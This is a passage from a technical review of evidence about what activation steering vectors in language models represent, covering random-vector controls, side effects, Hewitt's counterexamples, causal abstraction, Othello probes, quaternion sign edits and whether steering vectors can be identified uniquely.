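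Vectors for other concepts are a harder test than random ones, because they also come from real differences between activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, a 2026 study of vectors that make a model perform a task, shows why they are worth including. It found that the effect was selective in a Llama model. In a Qwen model, a random vector did much worse than the right one, but three vectors for other tasks matched or outperformed it.

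Side effects on other behaviours have to be measured directly, because the cosine similarity between two steering vectors predicts them poorly. Raj steered each of seven behaviours while measuring the other six, and compared each effect with the similarity of the two behaviours' vectors. Similarity weakly predicted whether the second behaviour would go up or down (a rank correlation of 0.29) and was almost unrelated to how much it would change (0.04).

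### Reversed signs and damaged models

Many studies both add and subtract the vector, and treat opposite effects as confirmation. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) did this with a vector for analogies in Gemma-2-9B. Adding it raised the analogy score from 2.74 to 3.53, and subtracting it on prompts that invite analogies lowered the score from 3.22 to 2.41. The study concludes that the vector works as a continuous dial in both directions.

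An effect that reverses when α changes sign is weak evidence by itself, because a small edit along a meaningless direction does the same. The study's other controls provide stronger evidence, since random vectors of equal length left its combined quality score unchanged. Failures to reverse are more informative, and Raj found some when the models wrote free text instead of choosing between two answers. A language model that was not told the condition scored each response from 0 to 4 for the behaviour.

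| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose when Raj steered in one direction and fell when Raj steered in the other. Hallucination rose in both directions. Perhaps disturbing a model makes it hallucinate more, in which case the vector's label has little to do with the effect. Yet all these settings came from multiple-choice tests in which steering had looked effective. Raj didn't check the scores against human judgements, so the small differences may not be reliable.

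Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the target. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors tend to degrade performance, often badly, and recommends measuring this on small versions of standard benchmarks and on ordinary text. Raj accepted a steering strength only if the statistical lower bound on each of three benchmarks stayed within a fixed loss. With a permitted loss of 1 percentage point, Raj's procedure selected no steering in 32 of 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit on new benchmark questions, perhaps partly because the samples were too small to confirm such a small loss. With a permitted loss of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings passed both tests.

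Passing was weak evidence that abilities outside the three benchmarks were intact. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, though with only 64 problems the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 conditions. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé treat preserving fluency and unrelated abilities as one kind of specificity, and preserving behaviours closely related to the target as another. The second kind is easier to overlook and more relevant to meaning. If a vector for refusing dangerous requests also makes a model refuse harmless ones, it might represent something broader than danger, even if the model's mathematical ability is unchanged.

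### Random directions that learn to steer

Equal-size controls assume that the vector carries whatever content the edit has. That assumption fails if the experimenter also fits the strength. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replaced the fixed strength with one computed afresh from each activation:

h → h + (c·h + b)d

Here d is the steering direction, and gradient descent learns c and b for every layer from a few example completions. At a fixed strength, random directions rarely steer the model. With learned strengths, a random direction or a single neuron at each layer was enough to steer it on several of the eleven tasks, although both usually did worse than directions taken from probes.

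The formula explains the result: the edit reads from c and writes to d, like the ROME edits to facts in GPT-2 XL, so it can respond differently to each input. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, c and b together contain 131,104 learned numbers. These can hold the information about the task, and d may be little more than a convenient direction for pushing the activations. A random control is fair only if its strengths are learned in the same way, and d is less specific when compared with such a control.

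Hsu and colleagues also tested steering directions learned by two fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT. These directions steered well but detected the concept only slightly better than random directions did. The directions taken from probes worked for both steering and detection. A direction can therefore be very good at producing a behaviour and still carry hardly any information about it.

### One vector for four tasks

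In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained vectors that each steer towards several unrelated behaviours. This suggests that steering towards a behaviour is not enough to show that a vector represents it. Hewitt challenges a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts. The first, "intensity as scaling", is that a longer vector along a concept's direction means more of the concept. The second, "composition as addition", is that the sum of two concepts' vectors represents both together.

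In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction v and four strengths. The training rewarded the desired responses and used a KL penalty to limit changes to the model's output probabilities. At each strength, v steers the model towards a different one of four tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. Under intensity as scaling, changing the strength should have produced more or less of one behaviour, not a different behaviour.

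In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, each steering the model towards a different task. Their sum steers it towards a third task unrelated to the first two.

Both results can occur in an ordinary network. Suppose x and y are the amounts of v₁ and v₂ in the activation, both zero before the edit, and three ordinary units set the strength of the three behaviours.

| Vector added | Task 1: max(0, x − y) | Task 2: max(0, y − x) | Task 3: max(0, x + y − 1) |
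|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| v₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A few more units can make one direction do different things at different strengths. The combination max(0, α − 1) − 2max(0, α − 2) + max(0, α − 3) is zero until α reaches 1, rises to 1 at α = 2, and is zero again from α = 3 onwards. A similar combination centred on α = 4 could switch on another behaviour. A language model has thousands of units in each layer, so in hindsight it's unsurprising that gradient descent can find a line through activation space that crosses several such regions. Hewitt found such a line in common language models with ordinary steering tasks.

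Most of the controls above would not detect this. At its first strength, the vector could affect the first task more than random vectors of equal size do, without affecting the other three, and the experimenter would name it after the first task. To find the problem, the experimenter would have to measure all four behaviours at a range of strengths.

One objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors, so the network may never use them on ordinary inputs, as with the DAS direction in GPT-2's MLP. A vector computed from a difference of averages at least starts from activations that real text produced.

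Hewitt anticipates this objection and disagrees. Averages of activations in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and Hewitt sees no reason to call them, or the directions that sparse autoencoders find, more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. The trained vectors also steer better and damage the text less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and grants that this may be possible.

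The challenge to define naturalness is fair, but better steering doesn't answer the objection, because the dispute is about what the network does without the edit. An artificial vector may well be the best tool for controlling the network. A reasonable first requirement is that v·h should vary with the concept on new, unedited inputs. The results for LoRA and ReFT suggest that this requirement is selective, since directions trained to steer mostly failed it while directions from probes passed. Meeting it would not be sufficient, as the inert birth-year probe showed, but a direction that tracks a concept on ordinary text and also steers towards it is better supported as natural than Hewitt's vectors need to be.

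So the experiments show that selective steering towards X at one strength is not enough evidence that a vector represents X. If it were, Hewitt's vector would represent four unrelated things. The experiments don't show that a refusal vector made from average activations has three other meanings at other strengths, or that no concept has a linear direction. Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear.

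### Scoring the intended change and the side effects separately

Two benchmarks build this concern into their scores. RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, uses swaps instead of additions to test whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds one attribute of an entity. For example, replacing the right part of the activation for "Paris" with the same part from "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Asia but still answer that people there speak French. The overall score is the average of how often the chosen attribute changes to the new value and how often the other attributes stay the same.

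The separate scores are more useful than their average. Replacing the entire activation could score close to 1 for the change and close to 0 for isolation, while doing nothing would score 0 and 1. Both average about 0.5, although neither separates one property from another.

In the original comparison, on Llama-2-7B, a version of DAS trained on both goals together performed best, ahead of sparse autoencoders, principal component analysis and methods that select individual neurons. This supports the view that attributes are spread over many neurons. But the DAS version was trained on the same criteria that the benchmark scores, and the dispute over DAS also applies to it.

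AxBench, from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues in 2025, tests steering in free text for many concepts. A language model gives each response three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. A response that only repeats "wedding" would therefore score zero overall, even with full marks for the concept.

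On two Gemma models, asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than every method that edits activations. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The methods ranked differently at detecting concepts, where the plain difference of averages was among the best. The two rankings measure different things, so a steering score, whether high or low, isn't good evidence about whether a direction has meaning.

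The choice of concepts matters too. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did not use AxBench's list because many of its concepts, which come from labels for autoencoder features, are too narrow to fit most prompts. For example, if a steered model doesn't work "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems" into an answer about cooking, the reason may be the prompt more than the vector.

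### How often steering fails on a single input

Fan and colleagues wrote a list of 150 concepts, from emojis to personas, and combined them with 50 prompts, three small language models, two kinds of vector and many steering strengths to generate 1.4 million responses. A judge model labelled each response a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The researchers excluded cases where the unsteered model already showed the concept.

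Between 11% and 23% of the responses were successes, depending on the model and the kind of vector. These rates cover all the strengths tested, including many that were too weak or too strong, so a vector with a carefully tuned strength would do better. As the strength rose, responses without the concept became rarer and incoherent ones more common, and successes peaked in between. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly in position and width between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, there was hardly any useful range between strengths that had no effect and strengths that made the responses incoherent. Surface features such as emojis had the lowest success rates, at 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for features of the discourse, such as asking a clarifying question.

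Testing at a single strength can therefore make a good vector look inert on one concept and destructive on another. Comparing raw strengths doesn't help, because in two of the three models, vectors from probes needed values of α about twenty times as large as differences of averages did.

Steering failures are at least partly predictable. Fan and colleagues compared steered and unsteered activations over the first six generated tokens and trained a classifier to predict whether the full response would be too weak, successful or incoherent. When the added vector was a difference of averages, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones, compared with about a third for guessing. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms. The outcome apparently depends on how the added vector interacts with the input, and that interaction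 is detectable early in the response.

Steering can also push a response the wrong way. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that effects vary widely between inputs and reverse on some, as in the gun-rights example. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the examples used to build the vector, using 36 sets of questions about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences h₊ − h₋ agreed with their average and when the positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the vector.

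Averaging the activation differences hides how closely they agree in direction. Suppose every difference for one behaviour is (1, 0), while the differences for a second behaviour are split equally between (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both behaviours yield the steering vector (1, 0). This vector matches every example of the first behaviour exactly, but its cosine similarity with each example of the second is only 0.32, because the largest part of every difference cancels out in the average. Braun suggests that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across behaviours, so some other property of the datasets could be responsible. Still, researchers can check the agreement without steering, and low agreement can indicate that a vector with a respectable average effect combines different changes.

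## Editing a value in a computation whose rules are known

Most steering experiments predict only that a behaviour will become more or less common, and many unrelated vectors can cause that. The prediction can be exact if the activation is thought to hold a value in a computation with known rules. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses addition as an example. In 17 + 25, adding 7 and 5 carries a 1 into the tens column, giving 42. In 30 + 47, nothing carries. If a model stores the carry along some direction, copying the value along that direction from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32. Random damage could easily change the answer, but it would hardly ever produce the predicted wrong answer in one sum after another.

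### A program, a mapping and a comparison

DAS relies on causal abstraction, which defines when a simple program correctly describes the inside of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. A mapping assigns each of the program's variables to some of the network's activations, and the program is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always gives the same output as making the matching swap in the activations.

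Geiger and colleagues use a puzzle about four shapes as their worked example. The program computes Y₁ (whether the first two shapes match) and Y₂ (whether the last two match), then answers True if Y₁ and Y₂ are the same. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons hold Y₁ and another four hold Y₂.

| Run | Y₁ | Y₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| base: pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square | True | False | False |
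| source: square, pentagon, triangle, triangle | False | True | False |
| base, with Y₂ copied from the source | True | True | True |

The base and source inputs both have the answer False, but the swap should produce True, and it does. The network can't have copied this answer from the source run, because that run's answer was also False. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of base and source for each variable. The network agrees with the program on all of them. A network that had memorised the 81 answers would be just as accurate on ordinary inputs, but it might not contain any neurons that pass this test. Networks that learn from data rarely agree with a program perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of swaps on which the two agree. They often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the mapping between the program's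 variables and the network's activations.

Ablation seems cruder than swapping activations. Geiger and colleagues show that an ablation experiment corresponds to a program with a variable for whether the concept is intact or erased, but none for the concept's value, so it can reveal that a network uses a concept without revealing how. Steering can change the output through an activation that is the same on every input, like the constant z in the French example, whereas swapping that activation between inputs does nothing.

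### Swaps that should change nothing

A related test makes swaps that should not change the output. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) illustrates it with a network that takes three numbers as input. According to the hypothesis, unit A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, unit B does the same for the second, and the output depends only on whether either check succeeds. When the input is (5, 6, 7), the experimenter may replace A's activation with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. Anything that depends only on the third number can come from a random input. The procedure works back from the output and makes every replacement the hypothesis allows in a single run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

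Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis specified what each of three attention heads checks. On a scale where the intact model scores 100% and randomly shuffled labels score 0%, two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%. The full version, tested by mixing activations from up to 51 inputs in one run, scored 72%. In another small model, a standard account of how transformers continue repeated sequences recovered only 35% of performance. Adding several more routes between layers to the account raised this to 86%.

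The scores help expose gaps in an explanation, but they partly depend on how much the hypothesis claims. A hypothesis that every activation depends on the entire input would score 100%, because it permits no replacements. One of the method's developers later wrote of the percentages, "I don't really know what those numbers mean". The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. Most importantly for questions about meaning, it replaces an activation only with one that supposedly has the same value, so it never tests what happens when the value changes.

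### Legal moves on an edited board

The board game Othello provided an early test of exact predictions in a trained network. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. The network received only the names of the tiles played, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction on new games was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without the games that start with a particular one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

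A probe with one hidden layer classified each tile as black, white or empty with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations by gradient descent until the probe classified one tile differently.

Suppose it is Black's turn, and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty tile, in that order. Black can play on the empty tile because that traps the white disc. If an edit turns the white disc black, the move becomes illegal, unless it traps discs along another line. But the edit may also make a different move legal, because Black can use the edited disc to trap white discs elsewhere. One edit should therefore raise the probability of some moves and lower that of others, depending on the rest of the board.

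Li and colleagues made 1,000 such edits that led to boards reachable in legal play. For each, they took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, then counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards are especially good evidence because the network can't have learned the right moves for them during training.

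After an edit at a single layer, the next layer tended to restore the original disc, so Li and colleagues repeated the edit at each of the last five layers. Only one linear step follows the last edit, so the experiment doesn't show where the network applies the rules.

The meaning of the activations was also less settled than it seemed. Simpler linear probes had failed to read the discs' colours, with error rates above 20%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in 2023. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a linear probe for colour receives contradictory evidence. When the discs were labelled by owner instead of colour, a simple linear edit was enough to change the predicted moves.

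The earlier edits succeeded under the wrong labels because changing a disc's colour on any one turn also changes its owner, so both labels predict the same legal moves. Even an exact prediction supports a label only over alternatives that predict something different. To tell these two labels apart, an experimenter could copy the value for a black disc from a position with Black to move into a position with White to move. If the value means "black", the model should still treat the disc as black, but if it means "mine", the model should treat the disc as white.

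Two later papers support this general account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then computes the legal moves from it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found very similar board features in seven language models trained on the game, though by comparing the models' activations instead of editing them.

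### Flipping a hidden sign

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Benjamin Shih, John Winnicki and Eric Darve designed a task in which the rival explanations predict different outputs. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter language models to follow a list of moves and write the state after each move.

One version of the task uses quaternions, a number system in which the order of multiplication matters. There are eight states: 1, i, j, k and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. Since i·j = k but j·i = −k, the same moves in a different order can lead to the same letter with the opposite sign. The model can work out the letter by tallying the moves, but to get the sign it has to keep track of their order. A second version uses the eight symmetries of a square, whose signs follow different rules. (In both versions,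 the model reads and writes arbitrary code letters, not mathematical symbols.)

If the current state is j and the next move is i, the correct next state is i·j = k, with a plus sign. Shih and colleagues edited the activation at the token for the current sign in layer 12 of a Qwen model. They added the difference between the average activations for −j and for j, restricted to a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the plus sign in the text unchanged. If later layers take the current sign from this activation, the model should compute i·(−j) = −k and write a minus sign.

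Editing the chosen subspace produced the predicted sign for 80% of new examples in the quaternion task and 91% in the square task. Edits of the same dimension in a random subspace, or in the directions outside the chosen one, produced it only about 2% of the time. Replacing the entire activation worked no better than editing the chosen subspace alone.

An edit could still produce the right sign without changing what the model takes the current state to be. Two controls test this.

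| Test | Prediction if the model applies the move to the edited state | Rival explanation | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| j edited to −j, next move i | minus | the model ignores the edit | plus |
| j edited to −j, next move −i | plus | the edit always favours minus | minus |
| activation for −j copied from a run where −i came next, next move here i | minus | the activation brings its old continuation with it | plus |

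The move-swap control, in the second row, keeps the edited state the same and changes only the move, so a vector that only favours one sign will fail. The model gave the sign that fitted the actual move more often than the sign that fitted the alternative, by 57 percentage points in the quaternion task and 68 in the square task.

The last row is the conflicting-continuation control. The prompt lists all the moves in advance, so the activation at the current sign might already contain the answer for the next one, in which case copying it would transfer that answer rather than the current state. To test this, Shih and colleagues took activations from real runs in which the next sign was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model followed the current move 80% of the time in the quaternion task and 90% in the square task, and the old continuation in the remaining cases. The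 activation evidently supplies a sign that the model combines with whatever move comes next.

The results were even stronger in a Mistral model, with 93% and 94% agreement on the basic test and margins of 84 to 89 points on the controls. They also held, though less clearly, when the Qwen model wrote its own record of states. In the square task, about 86% of runs followed the edited branch at each of the next three states. In the quaternion task, the edit determined the next sign in only 66% of runs, below the 70% threshold for success that Shih and colleagues had set in advance.

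They also traced how the model reads the edited sign. In the quaternion task, they removed 94% of the edit's effect by blocking a single attention connection, from the current sign to the place where the model computes the next one. Blocking the corresponding connection from the current letter left the effect intact. In the square task, no single connection accounted for more than 24% of the effect, but blocking a fixed set of four removed about 69%. Changing one or two dimensions of the activation was enough to edit the sign in both tasks, so a model can store a value in very few dimensions and still read it through several attention connections.

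A probe for the current sign would not have shown whether a model used it to compute the next one. The current sign appears in the text, so a probe could read it perfectly in the fine-tuned model, the original model and a model fine-tuned to give only final answers. In the last two, the edited sign determined the next one no more often than chance. This comparison is less informative than it looks for the quaternion task, because those two models had barely learned to compute the next sign (the best probe for it reached 54% and 52%).

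### Steering without the natural activation

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works in the same way. They used function vectors, a method from Eric Todd and colleagues. To make one for English-to-Spanish translation, the experimenter writes prompts with ten examples, such as "dog → perro" and "cat → gato", followed by a new English word, and shuffled versions that pair the words wrongly ("dog → gato"). The experimenter finds the attention heads whose outputs do most to restore correct answers on shuffled prompts, and averages those outputs over many correctly paired prompts to get the function vector. The experimenter then adds this vector to the activation at the last token of a shuffled prompt.

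In the quaternion task, a function vector for the sign produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. The function vector was about twice as large as the direct edit, their cosine similarity was 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the subspace that the direct edit used. The two edits are therefore different where the experimenter makes them, though a later layer might convert one into the other.

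Shih and colleagues ran their main comparison on two word tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much each edit to a shuffled prompt raised the right answer's log probability relative to a wrong answer's. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer with the corresponding activation from the correct prompt.

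| Edit at the last token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| correct prompt's activation, all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| correct prompt's activation, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| function vector, full strength | 54% | 82% |
| natural change on the same prompt, enlarged to match | 61% | −10% |
| average natural change, enlarged to match | 61% | 9% |
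| another task's function vector, same size | 67% | −3% |
| random direction, same size | 18% | −32% |

The natural change at that layer is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. The full-strength vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering at the natural size had little effect, and so did copying in the real activation, though both should have worked if steering merely recreated the model's own activation.

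The 100% in the first row is only a point of comparison, because the reference edit includes the last layer, and copying that layer's activation at the last token almost guarantees the correct prompt's answer. The failure at one layer also doesn't show that the model has no internal state for the task. The earlier tokens still carried activations from the shuffled prompt, which later layers could use. Shih and colleagues note that the state might be at another position, spread over several activations, or built in a later layer.

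The effect was specific to the function vector's direction only in Llama. Even there, the change that the prompt naturally produces had no clear effect when enlarged to the same size, so this specificity did not mean that the vector resembled anything the model does by itself. In Qwen, three other directions matched the function vector's effect. Two came from the same task, so their success isn't surprising, but the third came from a different task.

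In a further test, Shih and colleagues assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then reversed the assignment. The unedited models usually followed the new labels (93% of the time in Qwen and 70% in Llama), but the effect of steering did not reverse. This suggests that the vectors weren't a general signal for "the correct answer".

These comparisons cover one task and one layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. The model, task, layer and strength all differ between the two columns, so the results don't show that Llama models in general respond more selectively than Qwen models. The sign experiments show a model using an edited value as the rules require, but only in artificial tasks where training had taught it to write out every state.

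### Concepts without a rule

The word tasks have nothing equivalent to the next move, so Shih and colleagues couldn't repeat the full test on them. The same problem applies to honesty, because nobody can calculate what a model should write next if its honesty increases by a certain amount.

Partial versions of the test are still possible. For some concepts, known facts can replace rules, as in RAVEL's questions about cities. For honesty, an experimenter could imitate the move-swap control by changing the question. An edit that makes a model more honest should push it towards "yes" if it is asked whether Paris is in France, and towards "no" if it is asked whether Paris is in Spain. This would rule out a vector that simply favours the word "yes", but it wouldn't distinguish a vector for honesty from one for accuracy.

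When a model is mistaken, its honest answer differs from the accurate one. If it believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an honesty vector should make it say "Sydney", while an accuracy vector should, if anything, push it towards "Canberra". To run this test, the experimenter needs a measure of the model's belief that doesn't depend on the vector. Each such test can rule out a particular rival interpretation of the vector, whereas the rules of the quaternion task determine the right answer for every state and move.

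### What benchmarks report

Benchmarks apply the same kind of test to many models and methods. In most of their tasks, researchers know the right answer to every prompt but not how the model arrives at it, so they still have to guess what program the model runs.

Mueller and colleagues guessed that a model answers a multiple-choice question by computing the position of the right option and then retrieving the letter at that position. Suppose the base prompt labels its options A to D and the right one is fourth, while the source prompt labels them W to Z and the right one is second. Copying the position from the source run into the base run should make the model output "B", the second letter in the base prompt, whereas copying the letter should make it output "X". Copying the position with DAS at the best layer produced the predicted answer 91% to 100% of the time on simple questions about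 colours, depending on the model, and 84% to 88% of the time on easy science questions. This is good evidence that the models represent the position separately from the letter.

The carried 1 was much harder to find. The best result in Llama-3.1-8B was 65%, and in Gemma-2-2B no method did better than chance. Low scores like these don't show whether the models add in some other way or store the carry in a form that the tested methods can't isolate.

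As in the original RAVEL comparison, DAS generally did best. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

Mueller and colleagues knew the mechanism in only one case, a model they had trained to do the John-and-Mary task through a circuit of their own design. They scored methods by how often a connection in the circuit ranked above a connection outside it, where 0.5 is the expected score for guessing. Patching each connection separately and measuring the effect scored 0.28, which means it usually ranked connections outside the circuit above those inside it. A random ranking scored 0.44. Faster methods that estimate these effects from gradients scored 0.71 to 0.81, and a method that makes no interventions scored 0.71. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples for the slow patching method, and also point out that it measures each connection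 alone and can miss effects that depend on several together.

More flexible mappings may help find variables such as the carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on the benchmark, reports that methods using nonlinear functions substantially improved results. But a sufficiently flexible mapping can make almost any program fit almost any network, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better description.

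## How many explanations fit the same results: proofs and random-network baselines

Several incompatible explanations often predict the same experimental result, so a result that matches one of them exactly may not rule out the others. Fitting almost any program to almost any network is an extreme case of this problem.

### From an effect to a counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues apply Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to interpretability. Each level requires different evidence. A question about association needs only recorded activations, and a question about intervention needs an experiment over many prompts. A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt?

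Evidence from one level does not generally answer a question at the next level. A medical trial can show that a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 60%, but it can't show whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it.

Unlike with a patient, an experimenter can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with the same weights and one activation changed, so "What would the model have computed if this number had been zero?" has an exact answer. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled data. They are right about counterfactuals that involve concepts. To work out what a model would have written if it had been honest, an experimenter must already know which change to its activations amounts to honesty, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out.

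Steering has the same limitation. If adding αv makes the output vary with α, v is what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". "The model represents honesty" is a stronger claim, because it means v corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. A handle may instead mix several concepts, be one of many that work equally well, or exploit a shortcut the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would be more convinced if the vector also worked on other kinds of input and its edits combined properly with the model's other computations. The edited sign in the quaternion task met the second condition, because the model applied the next move to it.

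Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often papers make the stronger claim on weaker evidence. Readers could take roughly half the claims as going beyond the evidence. The count depends on how one interprets words such as "encodes", which some researchers may use only by convention.

### Evidence that leaves several answers

A quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one value for it. Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 7. They could be 4 and 3, or 10 and −3, so the sum is identifiable but the numbers aren't. All the pairs that fit the evidence form an equivalence class. Measuring the sum again, or more precisely, doesn't shrink this class. Learning that the first number is 1 more than the second leaves only 4 and 3.

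Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, if every favourable text in a collection is about films and every unfavourable one is about restaurants, no analysis of that collection alone can separate sentiment from topic.

How much must be identifiable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require identifying only the right subspace, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions within it.

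### Many steering vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a model's outputs can single out one steering vector. Their argument uses the Jacobian J, a table of sensitivities with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in h. For a small edit, the logits change according to

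o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now take a vector v₀ in the null space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The two-number example from the start shows how different these vectors can be. The output there was w·h with w = (1, 3), and adding (3, −1) to h did not change it. Adding (1, 0) raises the output by 1. So does adding (1, 0) − (3, −1) = (−2, 1), which points in almost the opposite direction.

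The argument is correct whenever a suitable v₀ exists, but it is less clear how many such directions a language model has. The Jacobian has many more rows than columns, so there may be no direction that leaves every logit exactly unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that edits along most directions barely change the logits. They report an effective dimension of about 60 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 116 and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. The effective dimension is the number of directions whose effect on the logits is more than a small fraction (such as 1%) of the strongest direction's effect, for edits of equal size. The other directions have weak effects, but not necessarily zero, so a large enough edit along one of them could still change the output.

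The Jacobian also depends on the prompt. If the sensitivities are (1, 3) on one prompt and (1, 0) on another, then adding (3, −1) doesn't change the first output but raises the second by 3. Collecting more prompts can therefore resolve the ambiguity unless all the prompts share a null space, though Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that it won't.

### Did the steering work?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on formality, politeness and humour. For each trait, they computed a steering vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then compared text steered with v to text steered with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. They scored each text from 0 to 1 using a formula based on marker words, sentence length and style.

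The scores were very similar. The difference between the averages, divided by the spread of the scores (Cohen's d), was typically 0.08 in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

But two vectors that do nothing would also produce similar scores, so it matters how much v changed the scores compared with no steering. The paper's tables don't give that comparison, but another of its results suggests that the change was small. Random perpendicular vectors without v scored 96% to 101% as high as v. If those vectors lay in the null space, they should have scored no better than unsteered text, which would be well below v if v had made the text much more formal. Either random directions steer as well as the vector chosen for the trait, which would be surprising given Raj's matched controls, or neither changed the scores much.

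The formality scores may have had little room to rise. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe differences of up to 0.022 in Qwen as less than 2.5% of the score, which suggests scores of around 0.9 out of 1. They also expected scores under the two edits to correlate strongly, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Randomness in how the models generate text might explain why the correlations were lower than expected.

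Another test measures how far each edit moves the next-token logits, which avoids the scoring formula. Adding a perpendicular vector to v moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as v itself had, depending on the model and trait. A vector in the null space would not have moved them.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison. The logits under v were only 0.47 to 0.73 times as far from those under v plus a perpendicular vector as from those under a random vector of the same length as v. They take this as evidence that perpendicular additions are unusually harmless, but the perpendicular vectors behaved like ordinary random directions, and simple geometry would produce the same result. Replacing v with a random vector changes the logits more than adding a vector to v does, because it also removes v. Suppose v shifts the logits by a, and a random vector shifts them by b in an unrelated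 direction. Adding the random vector to v then moves the logits by b, and replacing v with it moves them by √(a² + b²). For formality in Llama, a is 119 and b is 64, which gives a ratio of 0.48, and the published ratio is 0.47. When a and b are equal the ratio is 0.71, and the five ratios for Qwen lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

### What non-uniqueness threatens

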